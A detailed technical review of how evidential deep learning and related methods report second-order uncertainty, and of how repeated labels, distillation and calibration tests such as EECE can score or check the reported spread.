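Bengs and colleagues conclude that uncertainty does not decrease as the sample grows. The formula supports this for the printed loss, but in the simulation the uncertainty does decrease. The simulation is better evidence for another of their claims, that the reported uncertainty depends too little on the coin itself. They also simulated a biased coin that lands heads 5% of the time. With λ = 0.5 and 1,000 tosses, the entropies for the two coins are almost equal, at 5.98 and 5.93 bits. An honest learner would be much surer about the biased coin, with a standard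 deviation of about 0.007 compared with 0.016 for the fair coin. A variance of λ/(2N) is the same for both coins, so a λ that gives the honest standard deviation for the fair coin gives more than twice the honest value for the biased one.

Two of the paper's three theorems also need correcting. Under Theorem 2, if λ is too large, Q doesn't converge to certainty about the true probability as the data grow. Under Theorem 3, if λ is too small, the learner reports complete certainty at every sample size. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) points out that both proofs take the entropy of a spike to be 0, when for a density it is minus infinity. Any positive λ therefore gives complete certainty an infinite penalty. Theorem 3 fails, but the conclusion of Theorem 2 holds for every positive λ, which strengthens the original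 case against the penalty.

### One target behind several methods

Shen and colleagues prove the general version of the Beta formula, for any prior and any number of classes. With log loss and a Dirichlet prior, the best report is a Dirichlet distribution whose parameter for each class equals the prior's parameter plus 1/λ times the true probability of that class.

They also show that several methods with different justifications share this target. One is prior networks, which Malinin and Gales introduced in 2018. The engineer chooses a sharp Dirichlet distribution for each recorded class and trains the network to match it. In the 2019 version, this is equivalent to the averaged log loss with a penalty, and the usual settings correspond to λ = 0.01 or 0.001. The 2018 version measures the divergence in the opposite direction and has a different flaw. If an event has a 70% chance, the network's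 target is a mixture with 70% of its weight near certainty that the event will happen and 30% near certainty that it won't. Even a network that has learned the chance exactly is trained to report a wide Q, so purely aleatoric uncertainty looks epistemic.

The 2023 impossibility proof, which concerns losses on outcomes, applies to the methods above. In these methods the recorded class alone determines each example's target Q, so the divergence from Q is a loss on a single outcome. Shen and colleagues suggest that writing the losses as divergences from a target limits the proof's reach, which is right when the target comes from somewhere other than the outcome.

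The formula describes the best possible report with unlimited data, which real networks might not reach. Shen and colleagues tested this by training several evidential classifiers on samples of different sizes and measuring their epistemic uncertainty on held-out cases with the entropy method. Accuracy rose with the sample size, but epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant. Changing λ changed the estimates of aleatoric uncertainty, as the formula predicts.

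Jürgens and colleagues also tested the penalty in their simulation. They compared each network's Q with the reference distribution, which is the spread of forecasts from networks retrained on fresh data. With λ = 0.01, the intervals were wider than without a penalty but still far from the reference, especially for inputs between 0.5 and 1, where there were no training data. At that setting, the formula gives a 95% interval of about 40% to 60% wherever the true probability is one half, whether there are 100 examples or 1,000. They also tried six values of λ between 0 and 0.5, and none brought Q consistently close to the reference.

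They describe the penalty as a budget, because minimising a loss plus a penalty is equivalent to minimising the loss alone while keeping the total penalty over all training examples below a limit set by λ. Their theorem is fairly weak, since it proves only that for some λ and some input, Q differs from the reference distribution. The Beta formula gives a stronger result, that no single λ can be right for two inputs with equal true probabilities but very different amounts of training data nearby, because the best Q is identical for both.

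Charpentier and colleagues tried to avoid this by building the evidence into the network. Their posterior network estimates how densely the training examples of each class cluster around an input, multiplies that density by the number of examples in the class, and adds the result to the prior. This resembles a genuine count of relevant outcomes, but the training loss still has the same fixed target, so it pulls the count towards 1/λ on familiar inputs. In tests by Shen and colleagues, this design had no clear advantage over simpler ones on real images, and the density models could perform poorly even with a moderate number of dimensions.

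### Deep evidential regression

For numerical outcomes, Amini and colleagues proposed deep evidential regression in 2020. The network assumes that the outcome follows a bell curve with unknown mean μ and unknown variance σ². Its Q is a normal-inverse-gamma distribution over these two unknowns, with four parameters:

- γ is the best estimate of μ.
- ν is the number of imaginary measurements behind that estimate.
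- α measures the evidence about σ², and is worth 2α imaginary measurements.
- β sets the scale of σ².

Aleatoric uncertainty is the expected noise variance, β/(α − 1). Epistemic uncertainty is the variance of μ, β/[(α − 1)ν], which equals the aleatoric uncertainty divided by ν.

The method averages over Q before calculating the loss. The mean forecast is a Student-t distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than the normal. Its centre is γ, its squared width is β(1 + ν)/(να), and its 2α degrees of freedom control how heavy the tails are. Log loss is a proper loss of this mean forecast, so it doesn't reward false certainty as the averaged losses do. But a Student-t distribution has only three parameters and the network has to choose four, so many combinations of ν and β give the same curve, and no set of outcomes can distinguish them.

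The table shows four such combinations with α = 2 and a width of 1. All of them fit every possible outcome equally well.

| ν | β | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | 2ν + α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 20 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.11 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.98 | 2.02 |

A user would conclude from the first row that the outcome is noisy and the model has almost nothing left to learn about it, but from the last row that the outcome is almost noiseless and the model has learned little about it.

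To resolve this, Amini and colleagues add a penalty, λ|y − γ|(2ν + α), which is the size of the error multiplied by the total evidence. It is meant to discourage the model from reporting much evidence for a forecast that turns out to be wrong. (Meinert and colleagues note that ν + 2α would match the count of imaginary measurements better.) But every noisy outcome produces some error, even when the model is as good as possible. The penalty therefore always favours a smaller ν, and the network can adjust β to keep the fit unchanged as it reduces ν. The total loss pushes the network down the table, towards reporting that all the uncertainty is epistemic, however much data it has.

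In practice the method gives more sensible results than this. To explain why, Meinert and colleagues repeated an experiment by Amini and colleagues in which y is x³ plus noise with a standard deviation of 3. They trained 50 networks, each on 1,000 points with x between −4 and 4, and tracked the parameters during training.

The pressure on ν is proportional to the current error, so ν falls quickly early in training, when the errors are large, and nearly stops changing as the fit improves. Its final value depends mainly on the errors in the first few passes through the data, so the reported epistemic uncertainty largely reflects how fast the network learned each part of the curve. The link between ν and β slows the fall further. When Meinert and colleagues tried a similar penalty without this link, ν dropped to almost zero immediately and was useless.

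The networks reported high epistemic uncertainty for x outside the training range, as Amini and colleagues had found. But their estimates of the aleatoric standard deviation peaked at about 0.7, when the true noise had a standard deviation of 3 everywhere. The width of the Student-t distribution was close to 3, so the networks had learned the noise but reported most of it as epistemic uncertainty. With α near 2, as in these networks, a width of 3 implies a total variance of about 18, and an aleatoric standard deviation of 0.7 accounts for less than 3% of it.

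Meinert and colleagues propose using the width as the aleatoric estimate and 1/√ν as an indicator of epistemic uncertainty. They also divide the error in the penalty by the width, so that ordinary noise isn't treated as ignorance. To test this, they simulated a flat line with a narrow spike that the network couldn't fit, and made the noise variance 100 times greater to the right of the spike than to the left. With the original penalty, the epistemic estimate around the spike was lopsided because it included some of the noise. With the new penalty and a simplified version of the network, the estimate was roughly symmetric but varied more between training runs. They don't claim to have solved the underlying problem.

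Jürgens and colleagues ran the cubic experiment with an entropy penalty instead of Amini's. The forecasts of y were close to those of ordinary networks, but the epistemic estimates did not match the reference distribution. Networks trained on the same data with different random starting weights also produced very different parameters, which is expected when many combinations fit equally well.

### Why the rankings can still be useful

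Evidential methods have done well in published tests, and the theory above doesn't contradict this. Most of the tests check whether a model is less certain about unfamiliar inputs than familiar ones, for example whether a classifier trained on animals and vehicles can flag a picture of a house number. To pass, a model only has to rank inputs by uncertainty, which it can do well even if the spread it reports is badly wrong. Multiplying all the evidence by 100 would make every reported standard deviation about ten times smaller without changing the ranking.

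The training loss fixes the evidence only for inputs like those in the training data. On other inputs the network extrapolates, and it often happens to produce less evidence. Some methods, including prior networks, encourage this by also training on unfamiliar examples with a flat Q as the target. Shen and colleagues show that this is almost the same method as energy-based detection, an existing way to spot unfamiliar inputs. An energy-based detector adds up a classifier's exponentiated logits and treats a high total as a sign that the input is familiar. The total evidence in an evidential classifier is used in the same way. With ten classes and λ = 0.001, for example, the target total is 1,010 for familiar inputs and 10 for unfamiliar ones.

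Their experiments fit this interpretation. They trained evidential classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with λ between 0.0001 and 0.1, and tested whether the classifiers could detect images from four other sources. Smaller values of λ always improved detection. At λ = 0.0001, the training target for a familiar photograph is evidence worth 10,000 outcomes, although the data contain only one outcome per photograph. The best detectors therefore had the most inflated evidence for familiar images. An engineer who chooses λ by detection score will tend to get a Q that is far too narrow wherever the model has data.

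Meinert and colleagues found something similar when they reran a test by Amini and colleagues, in which a network trained on more than 27,000 images estimates distances from photographs of indoor scenes. Discarding the pixels with high epistemic uncertainty reduced the average error, but the estimate of that uncertainty was nearly identical to the width of the Student-t distribution, which mostly reflects noise. Their own replacement for that estimate, 1/√ν, was less useful. They then trained an ordinary network that predicts a mean and a variance but makes no second-order forecast. Between 26,000 and 45,000 training steps, its stated standard deviation became less calibrated but better at separating familiar scenes from unfamiliar ones. Much of the benefit in this task may therefore not require a second-order forecast.

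These methods are easiest to justify as heuristics when a high reading leads to a simple action, such as passing an image to a person. Meinert and colleagues argue that the exact value then matters less, and that a signal is valuable if it takes little computation and needs no unfamiliar examples in training. They also suggest that the speed of learning could carry real information about uncertainty. This wouldn't contradict the impossibility proof, which covers only the report that minimises the loss, not how a network moves towards it during training. But a signal that depends on the course of training may change with the learning rate, the starting weights or the length of training, so an engineer would need to check it again after changing any of them.

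The evidence a model reports may rank inputs usefully, but that doesn't justify reading the values as amounts. A hospital could send the 5% of scans with the least reported evidence to a specialist if tests on its own scans show that the model makes more errors on them. Those tests wouldn't justify treating the central 95% of Q as a range that contains the true risk, or comparing the evidence reported by two models trained with different values of λ.

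### Distillation as a replacement

Shen and colleagues trace the problem to using a single trained network, which leaves out the uncertainty about which network the data support. Their remedy, a form of distillation, is to train several networks and then train one more to reproduce the range of their forecasts. If five networks give a mole a 55%, 60%, 70%, 75% and 90% chance of being benign, the final network learns a Q with a mean near 70% and a standard deviation near 0.12. The impossibility proof doesn't apply because the final network learns from five probabilities for the same input instead of one outcome.

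Earlier versions obtained the different forecasts by training networks from different random starting weights or by randomly switching off parts of one network. Shen and colleagues instead train each network on a different random subset of the data, which they call bootstrap distillation. They compared these methods with six conventional evidential ones on CIFAR-10 and the harder CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They tested how well each method detected images from other sources and identified the model's own mistakes. The conventional methods performed about equally well, regardless of their first-order loss or whether they used density models or unfamiliar training examples. Bootstrap distillation and the version with random starting weights did better, especially on CIFAR-100. With bootstrap distillation, epistemic uncertainty also fell as the training set grew.

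Training the extra networks takes more computation, although the final network still needs only one pass for each forecast. The engineer also still influences the spread by choosing the subset size. For a coin, subsets of half the tosses, drawn without replacement, give estimates that vary about as much as they would between fresh data sets of the full size. Subsets of nine tenths overlap so much that the standard deviation is three times too small. Uncertainty that shrinks as data is added may therefore still be the wrong size.

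Distillation also passes on any error that all the networks share. If every subset under-represents a skin type, the networks may all give the same wrong forecast, and the final network will then report a narrow Q around it. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman's 2025 criticism that second-order methods overlook bias applies here too.

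## Scoring second-order forecasts with repeated outcomes

The impossibility proof does not apply when several real outcomes are collected for each input, just as it does not apply to distillation. With two independent outcomes per input, a loss can reward honest reporting of the variance, and each further outcome lets it do the same for one more property of Q.

### Two tosses of the same coin

One forecaster's coin came from the drawer, where half the coins land heads 10% of the time and half land heads 90% of the time. This forecaster and the fair-coin forecaster both give a single toss a 50% chance of heads, but they disagree about two tosses of the same coin. The drawer coin's chance of two heads is the average of 0.1² and 0.9², or 0.41, compared with 0.25 for the fair coin. For each coin, two tails are as likely as two heads, so the drawer coin gives the same result twice in 82% of pairs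 and the fair coin in 50%.

Any report Q implies a probability for each possible pair, so one can score it by log loss on the pair.

| Coin | Expected loss of reporting "certain of 0.5" | Expected loss of reporting the even split |
|---|---|---|
| Bent coin from the drawer | 1.386 | 1.165 |
| Fair coin | 1.386 | 1.650 |

Each forecaster now does better by being honest. The proof for single outcomes relied on the expected loss being linear in θ. With two tosses, the expected loss is quadratic in θ because the probability of two heads is θ², so its average over Q depends on the variance of Q as well as the mean.

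However, honest reporting may lower the expected loss only slightly. When the evidence supports Beta(8,4), a model that reports it honestly has an expected log loss of 1.270 on a pair, while one that reports Beta(800,400) has 1.273. The average gap would reach twice its standard error only after about 2,800 pairs, each from a different coin with the same evidence. A loss on pairs can therefore correct a nearly tenfold error in the standard deviation, but only with many pairs.

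### What k outcomes can reward

With k tosses, the probability of any given number of heads is a polynomial in θ of degree k, so its average over Q depends only on the first k moments of Q (the averages of θ, θ², ..., θ^k). The impossibility proof therefore still applies in a weaker form. If two second-order forecasts share their first k moments, the forecasters who believe them expect the same loss from every report, so no loss on k outcomes can ensure that both report honestly. Log loss on k outcomes does reward reporting the right moments, because the first k moments and the probabilities of 0 to k heads determine each other.

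Suppose a second drawer contains 32% coins that always land tails, 36% fair coins and 32% coins that always land heads.

| Result | Even split between 0.1 and 0.9 | Weights 0.32, 0.36, 0.32 on 0, 0.5, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 heads in 2 tosses | 0.410 | 0.410 |
| 3 heads in 3 tosses | 0.365 | 0.365 |
| 4 heads in 4 tosses | 0.328 | 0.343 |
| 2 heads in 4 tosses | 0.049 | 0.135 |

Tossing each coin two or three times can't distinguish the drawers, even though the first contains no fair coins and the second contains no merely biased ones. Four tosses can, most easily through how often they give two heads and two tails, because only the fair coins produce that result often.

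Under the Brier score, the aleatoric uncertainty is the average of θ(1 − θ), which depends only on the first two moments of θ and equals 0.09 for both drawers. Under the entropy method, it is 0.47 bits for the first drawer and 0.36 bits for the second. Pairs of outcomes are therefore enough to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty under the Brier score, but not under the entropy method. They are also enough if every report must be a Beta distribution, because the mean and variance then determine both of its parameters.

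### Letting a model see the first answer

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) turns scoring on pairs into a training method. A network predicts one answer from the input alone, then a second from the input and the first answer. Training minimises ordinary log loss on the pair. The title refers to copying from a neighbour in an exam, which can help only a student who doesn't know the subject.

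If the network can tell that a coin is fair, seeing one head leaves its forecast for the second toss at 50%. If it only knows that the coin came from the drawer, one head makes a 90% coin much more likely, and the best forecast for the second toss rises to 0.41/0.5 = 82%. The variance of the true probability follows from the size of this change:

variance for answer y = p(y) × [p(y again, after seeing y) − p(y)].

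For the bent coin, this is 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16, the variance of the even split. The network needs real pairs only during training. Afterwards, a user can feed it its own answer as though an expert had given it, and measure how much the forecast changes.

Johnson and colleagues prove that a network is calibrated on pairs exactly when it is second-order calibrated, meaning that among the inputs it treats alike, it reports the correct mean, variances and covariances of the true probabilities. It doesn't report a whole Q, but a variance V is enough for a rough interval. At most 5% of such inputs can have a true probability further than √(V/0.05) from the forecast. This distance is about 0.09 for a standard deviation of 0.02. For the bent coin it is more than 1, so the interval covers every probability from 0 to 1.

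Language models have so many possible replies, each with a tiny probability, that a variance is hard to interpret. Johnson and colleagues instead use a ratio, the probability of a reply divided by its probability after the model has seen that same reply. If θ is the true probability of the reply, the ratio is (average θ)² / (average θ²). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the share of cases in which θ is above zero. One minus the ratio is therefore an upper limit on the chance that the reply is one the real experts would never give.

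They tested this on a small language model trained on pairs of true statements about the digits of π. For the 2,506th digit, which the model had not learned, it gave "Sure, that's six" a probability of 0.8%, rising to 3.2% once the statement had appeared in its input. The ratio of the two is 0.25. For "That's an even number", the ratio was 0.53. Dividing by the second probability removes the effect of phrasing, leaving roughly the chance that the statement is true. Over 120 sampled statements for each of the first 3,000 digits, the share of false statements was usually slightly below the limit. But the ratio sometimes exceeded 1, which can't happen in a calibrated model, and it occasionally reached 10,000 or more when the first statement was garbled.

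In another experiment, a model imitated expert routes across a grid with a frozen lake, part of which was unsafe. The experts always knew which part, but the model could see it only half the time. When it was hidden, any route over the lake might have crossed the unsafe part, which no expert would do, so routes over the lake had low ratios. Rejecting routes whose ratio differed from 1 by more than 0.05 left only those around the lake.

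Pairs can also be used to correct a model that wasn't trained on them. For a yes-or-no event with forecast q and two outcomes y₁ and y₂, the product (y₁ − q)(y₂ − q) averages (θ − q)², the squared gap between the true probability and the forecast for that input. RankECE multiplies the errors of neighbouring cases in a similar way but detects only miscalibration. Forecaster A, who says 30% when the true chances are 10% and 50%, has a calibration error of 0, but A's products on pairs average 0.04. Johnson and colleagues use held-out pairs to rescale a model's reported variances until its intervals are valid, without assuming anything about how θ depends on the input. They demonstrated this with a million pairs.

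### From pairs to k labels

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, by Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, extends the method from pairs to any number of labels. Its running example is a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a broken bone needs a cast.

1. Divide the inputs into groups that the model treats alike, such as all the scans for which it gives a probability between 60% and 65%. This division is the partition.
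2. Ask k doctors for independent opinions on each of many scans in a group, and record the proportion who say "cast". Three out of five gives 0.6. Such a record is a k-snapshot.
3. Compare the snapshots that the model predicts for the group with the ones observed. If the two distributions match in every group, the model is kth-order calibrated.

For k = 1 this is ordinary calibration, and for k = 2 the property Johnson and colleagues study. As k grows, it approaches full higher-order calibration, in which Q equals the mixture of true probabilities in the group.

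The rate follows from the noise in a snapshot. The share of "cast" opinions among k doctors has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√k) around θ. If a model's predicted snapshots are within a distance ε of the observed ones, its Q is within ε + c/(2√k) of the true mixture, where c is the number of classes. The distance is the smallest average change in the probabilities, summed over the classes, that would turn one distribution into the other. With two classes and 100 labels per scan, the second term is 0.1, or 5 percentage points in the probability of a cast. Halving it takes four times as many labels. With ten classes and 50 labels, it is 0.71 on a distance that can't exceed 2, so the guarantee is weak.

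For small k, treating the fraction of positive labels in a snapshot as a probability can be misleading. Two flips of a fair coin match half the time, so the fraction of heads in a pair has a variance of 0.125 even though θ is always 0.5. The moments of θ can be estimated without this distortion, because the average of θ^m equals the chance that m labels picked at random from the same snapshot are all positive, for any m up to k.

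An engineer can train a model to be kth-order calibrated by treating every possible snapshot as a separate class and minimising log loss. To recalibrate an existing model instead, the engineer sorts a calibration set with k labels per input into groups by the model's ordinary forecast, then replaces each group's forecast with the collection of snapshots in that group. Recalibration usually takes less labelling because only the calibration set needs repeated labels.

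The general guarantees require a lot of data. To estimate a group's aleatoric uncertainty within 0.1, on a scale where a fair coin has 1, the two-class bound requires about 74,000 pairs at 95% confidence. This bound is very conservative: under the Brier score, aleatoric uncertainty on that scale is twice the share of pairs that disagree, and about 400 pairs can estimate it that precisely. With more classes, the main difficulty becomes the number of possible snapshots. Ten classes allow 55 different pairs of labels, 2,002 sets of five and more than 12 billion sets of 50.

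In return, the user gets a Q whose central 95% range has a definite meaning, which the evidential methods could not provide. If the match is perfect, that range contains the true probability for 95% of the inputs in the group. If the match has a small error, the user has to widen the range. For two classes and an error of 0.01, widening it by 10 percentage points at each end guarantees that it contains the true probability for at least 90% of the inputs.

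### Tests on photographs with fifty labels each

Both papers test their methods on CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which Peterson and colleagues collected at least 50 independent labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The label proportions serve as the true probabilities, so one can compare a reported variance with the forecast's actual squared error.

Johnson and colleagues first trained their networks on another version of the data with three labels per image, then used half of CIFAR-10H for further training and half for testing. The competing methods received the same labels, but as separate examples instead of pairs. A harder version of the task added classes and scrambled the centre of each image. The figures below are sums over classes, averaged over eight training runs. "Mismatch" is the calibration error of the reported variance, computed with 100 bins.

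| Method | Reported variance | Actual squared error | Mismatch | Reported, harder task | Actual, harder task | Mismatch, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.039 | 0.014 | 0.148 | 0.134 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.377 | 0.031 | 0.418 | 0.387 |
| Approximate Gaussian process | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.048 | 0.033 | 0.145 | 0.112 |
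| Pairs, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.018 | 0.134 | 0.154 | 0.022 |
| Pairs, approximate Gaussian process | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.009 | 0.153 | 0.150 | 0.011 |

The two rows with an approximate Gaussian process, which adds a Bayesian output layer to the network, give the fairest comparison. On the ordinary task, training on pairs reduced the mismatch from 0.048 to 0.009 without changing the actual error or the accuracy of 94.9%. The ensemble's reported variance was the same on both tasks even though its actual error nearly tripled, so agreement among its networks did not show that they were right. The networks trained on pairs sometimes overfitted and produced negative variances, which Johnson and colleagues discouraged with a small penalty.

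Ahdritz and colleagues took a network trained on single labels and recalibrated it on half of CIFAR-10H. They sorted the images into 100 groups by predicted class and confidence, and measured how far each image's estimated aleatoric uncertainty was from the true average in its group.

| Labels per calibration image | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in aleatoric uncertainty | 0.501 | 0.307 | 0.158 | 0.088 | 0.026 |

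An ensemble that used no repeated labels had an error of 0.308, so using two labels per image did no better. But this test measured entropy on the raw snapshots, which puts small k at a disadvantage. Estimating uncertainty under the Brier score from the moments would probably have made pairs look better. The large improvement at 50 labels is also unsurprising, because the "true" probabilities are the proportions among 50 or so labels.

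The scale of these errors is doubtful too. With k = 1, the estimated aleatoric uncertainty is always zero because a single label can't show disagreement, so the average error should equal the average entropy of the annotators' labels. The paper reports 0.17 for that entropy but 0.501 for the error. The error falls steadily with k, as the theory predicts, and this trend is better evidence than any individual value.

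The images with the highest ratio of epistemic to aleatoric uncertainty were mostly unusual views or close crops that people recognised easily. An engineer could hope to improve the model on those. The most aleatoric images were mostly of poor quality, but a few, including one of a cat in a person's arms, looked clear and still divided the annotators.

### Which spread becomes honest

A forecaster who believes Q about one coin, and expects k tosses of it, has a reason to report the first k moments of Q. Training instead averages the loss over many inputs, so the report with the lowest average loss is the distribution of true probabilities among the inputs that the model treats alike, or another distribution with the same first k moments. Of the three targets for the spread, this is the one that a loss on repeated outcomes rewards a trained model for reporting.

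The mixture can match a belief. Suppose a large population of coins has biases spread evenly between 0 and 1. A model sees ten tosses of each coin, and its training loss uses two more. Among the coins that showed 7 heads in the first ten tosses, the true biases follow Beta(8,4). Someone who started from a flat prior and saw the same tosses would have the same distribution as their belief, because the flat prior matches the spread of biases in the population.

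In most applications the model sees a photograph or a scan instead of a record of past outcomes, so the mixture differs from the reference distribution. More training data then improves the estimate of the mixture without narrowing it. As with single outcomes, the loss doesn't reward reporting the reference distribution. A network trained on only 200 pairs may report a badly wrong mixture, and readers may not be able to tell from the report how little data it had, but testing the network on held-out pairs would reveal the problem.

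### Finding independent outcomes

Repeated outcomes are easiest to get when the outcome is a judgement. Besides CIFAR-10H, *Counterfactual Inference of Second Opinions* (2022) uses 20,426 expert predictions on 1,560 natural images, about 13 per image. A developer who trains a small model to imitate a large one can also sample the large model's answers as often as the budget allows.

But the labels determine what θ means. With several doctors per scan, θ is the chance that a randomly chosen doctor would recommend a cast, not the chance that the patient needs one. If every doctor makes the same mistake, each pair of labels agrees and the model can honestly report almost no uncertainty about θ. Likewise, a small model trained on samples from a large one learns about the large model's probabilities, including its errors. The health outcome happens only once per patient, and so does the weather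 on a particular morning. Two rain gauges in the same street don't help, because they record the same rain.

The labels must also be independent once the input is fixed. Suppose every image in a group is truly ambiguous, with θ = 0.5, but the second annotator copies the first in a fifth of cases. Both then say "yes" 30% of the time instead of 25%, and the model reports a standard deviation of 0.22 when the true value is 0. The opposite error occurs if the same two annotators label every image and one says "yes" 70% of the time while the other says it 30% of the time. Both say "yes" in only 21% of cases, which implies a negative variance. Drawing annotators at random from a large pool for each image prevents the second error, but not the first if people with similar training tend to make the same choice on the same image. *Counterfactual Inference of Second Opinions* allows for this by sorting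 experts into groups whose members may share a source of noise.

Every repeated label uses money that could have bought a label for a new input. With a budget of 10,000 labels, an engineer can label 10,000 images once or 5,000 twice. Ahdritz and colleagues leave the best balance open. A sensible compromise is to train on single labels and save the repeated ones for recalibration and testing. A few hundred pairs per group can be enough there to expose a large error in the variance.

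None of these guarantees holds if the population changes. If someone refills the drawer with fair coins, a model trained on the old drawer still reports a variance of 0.16, although the correct value is now 0. Its mean forecast of 50% is still calibrated, so a test on single tosses would not detect the error. A hospital that adopts a model from elsewhere would therefore need second opinions on some of its own scans to check the variances it reports.

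Researchers have not settled on a standard test of this kind. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) excludes second-order forecasts partly because no method of evaluating them is broadly accepted. It also notes that the best action under expected utility depends only on the mean forecast, but this is true only of decisions that can't wait for more information.

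## How to test the reported spread of a trained model

Most test sets contain one outcome per case, and most models that report a spread were never trained on repeated outcomes. An ensemble gives one forecast per network. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, and each draw from that distribution gives a forecast. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network several times with random parts switched off. An examiner can treat the list of forecasts as a sample from Q, or as a set with no probabilities attached to its members. Several tests are meant to check these reports, but some of them don't depend on the spread.

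### Epistemic calibration

Hoarau proposes a test of whether a model's epistemic uncertainty can be trusted. A model is epistemically calibrated if, among the cases where it reports the same Q, the event happens with a frequency equal to the mean of Q. This is stricter than ordinary calibration, which groups cases by the mean forecast alone.

Hoarau proves an equivalent condition that appears to check the spread. Let r be the frequency of the event among the cases with a given Q. The model is epistemically calibrated if and only if, for every Q, the average squared distance between r and first-order forecasts drawn from Q equals the variance of Q. The individual forecasts should therefore miss the observed frequency by as much as they vary.

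The expected epistemic calibration error, or EECE, measures departures from this condition. For an ensemble, the examiner calculates it as follows.

1. Write down the list of the members' forecasts for each case, and sort similar lists into bins.
2. In each bin m, find the frequency f_m of the event and the average forecast c_{h,m} of each member h.
3. Average (f_m − c_{h,m})² over the members.
4. Find the variance of the members' forecasts for each case, and average it over the bin to get v_m.
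5. Take the absolute difference between the results of steps 3 and 4, and average it over the bins, weighted by the number of cases:

EECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |average over h of (f_m − c_{h,m})² − v_m|.

The average squared distance splits up as it did for the averaged Brier score. With m now standing for the mean of Q,

average of (r − θ)² over Q = variance of Q + (r − m)².

Setting the left side equal to the variance of Q cancels the variance and leaves (r − m)² = 0, which requires only that the mean is right. Hoarau's proof consists of this step, but the paper presents the condition as a check on the size of the reported uncertainty.

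Suppose every coin has a 0.5 probability of heads. A model that always reports an even split between 0.1 and 0.9 passes, because both forecasts are 0.4 from the observed frequency, and the squared distance of 0.16 equals the reported variance. A model that is always certain of 0.5 also passes, because both numbers are 0. If the coins instead came from a drawer in which half have a 0.1 probability of heads and half have 0.9, both models would still pass, but the one reporting the even split would now be the honest one. No test that only compares reports with the frequencies of single outcomes can separate the two models. A test that uses two independent outcomes per case can, as in kth-order calibration.

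Grouping by Q can still reveal errors that ordinary calibration misses. Suppose a model's mean forecast is 50% for every patient, with a wide spread for half of them and a narrow spread for the rest. If the event happens to 70% of the first half and 30% of the second, the ordinary calibration error is 0. Grouping by Q reveals an error of 20 points in each half, and the EECE is 0.04. Here the spread contains information about the outcome that the mean should have reflected. Hoarau proves that in an epistemically calibrated model, the spread doesn't help predict the outcome once the mean is known.

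### What EECE found on toy data and photographs

Hoarau first trained models on two overlapping clouds of points with known true probabilities. Bayesian logistic regression was almost perfectly calibrated. It suits this problem because the best boundary between the clouds is a straight line. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, did worst among the methods that produce a genuine Q. The forest's EECE fell from 0.07 with 10 training examples to 0.007 with more than 50, and rose almost tenfold as Hoarau corrupted more of the inputs.

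The second test used CIFAR-10, divided into ten yes-or-no tasks such as "truck or not". DropConnect and Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switch off parts of a network, did well, with an EECE of about 0.01 or less on every task. Hoarau ranks the random forest last among the methods with a genuine Q and Bayesian logistic regression second to last, arguing that the regression's straight boundaries are too simple for complex images. But the regression's EECE rounds to 0.00 on nine of the ten tasks and is 0.24 on trucks, where its ordinary calibration error is also high, at 0.19. The truck result looks more like one failed fit than a general weakness.

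The random forest's result is harder to interpret. Its EECE is about 0.04 on nearly every task. Because EECE is on a squared scale, miscalibration alone would have to average about 0.2 to produce that, yet the forest's ordinary calibration error averages only 0.03. The binning may partly explain the gap. The forest has 100 trees, so each case is a list of 100 numbers, and Hoarau sorted these lists into only 100 bins, so cases in the same bin can have quite different lists.

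Suppose a two-member ensemble forecasts 0.1 and 0.9 for half of the cases in a bin, and 0.9 and 0.1 for the other half. Each member's average is 0.5, and v is 0.16. If the event happens half the time, the mean forecast is perfectly calibrated, but the bin contributes an error of 0.16. If the event happens 90% of the time, the mean forecast is 40 percentage points too low, but the bin contributes no error. Hoarau proves that EECE converges to the right value as the bins shrink and the data grow. With 10,000 toy cases and an ensemble of ten networks, about 200 bins worked best. For models with many members, it is probably safer to group cases by the mean and variance of Q and compare the mean with the frequency directly.

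### Can any mixture of the forecasts be calibrated?

Some researchers prefer to treat an ensemble's forecasts as a set without weights, often called a credal set. For a yes-or-no event, networks that forecast 20%, 35% and 50% define the range from 20% to 50%, because any probability in that range is a mixture of their forecasts. The sets are valid if, for every input, the set contains the true probability. They should also be small, since a range from 0% to 100% is always valid but uninformative.

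One outcome per input isn't enough to test validity, so *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues, 2025) tests a weaker property, whether some mixture of the members' forecasts is calibrated. A valid set always has such a mixture, because the true probabilities are one. If no mixture is calibrated, the set must exclude the true probabilities for at least some inputs.

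*On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets* (2022) introduced the first test of this kind. That test used the same weights for every input and tried weights at random. The 2025 version lets the weights vary between inputs, because one network may be better on sharp photographs and another on blurred ones.

1. On one set of labelled cases, train a small extra network that takes an input and outputs a weight for each ensemble member. Its loss is a proper loss plus γ times an estimate of calibration error, where γ is a number the examiner chooses.
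2. Use these weights to calculate a mixed forecast for each case in a separate test set.
3. Test the mixed forecasts for calibration with simulated outcomes, as for a single model, and reject the set if the real calibration error exceeds 95% of the simulated ones.

Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues checked the procedure on artificial data, with 400 test cases and 100 repetitions. The yes-or-no experiment used two members, and the true probability lay either between their forecasts or outside them. At each significance level, the share of false alarms was close to the intended one. It was sometimes higher because weights learned on one sample aren't quite the best for another. The 2022 test was generally too cautious. Both tests nearly always detected a true probability outside the range, even very close to the edge.

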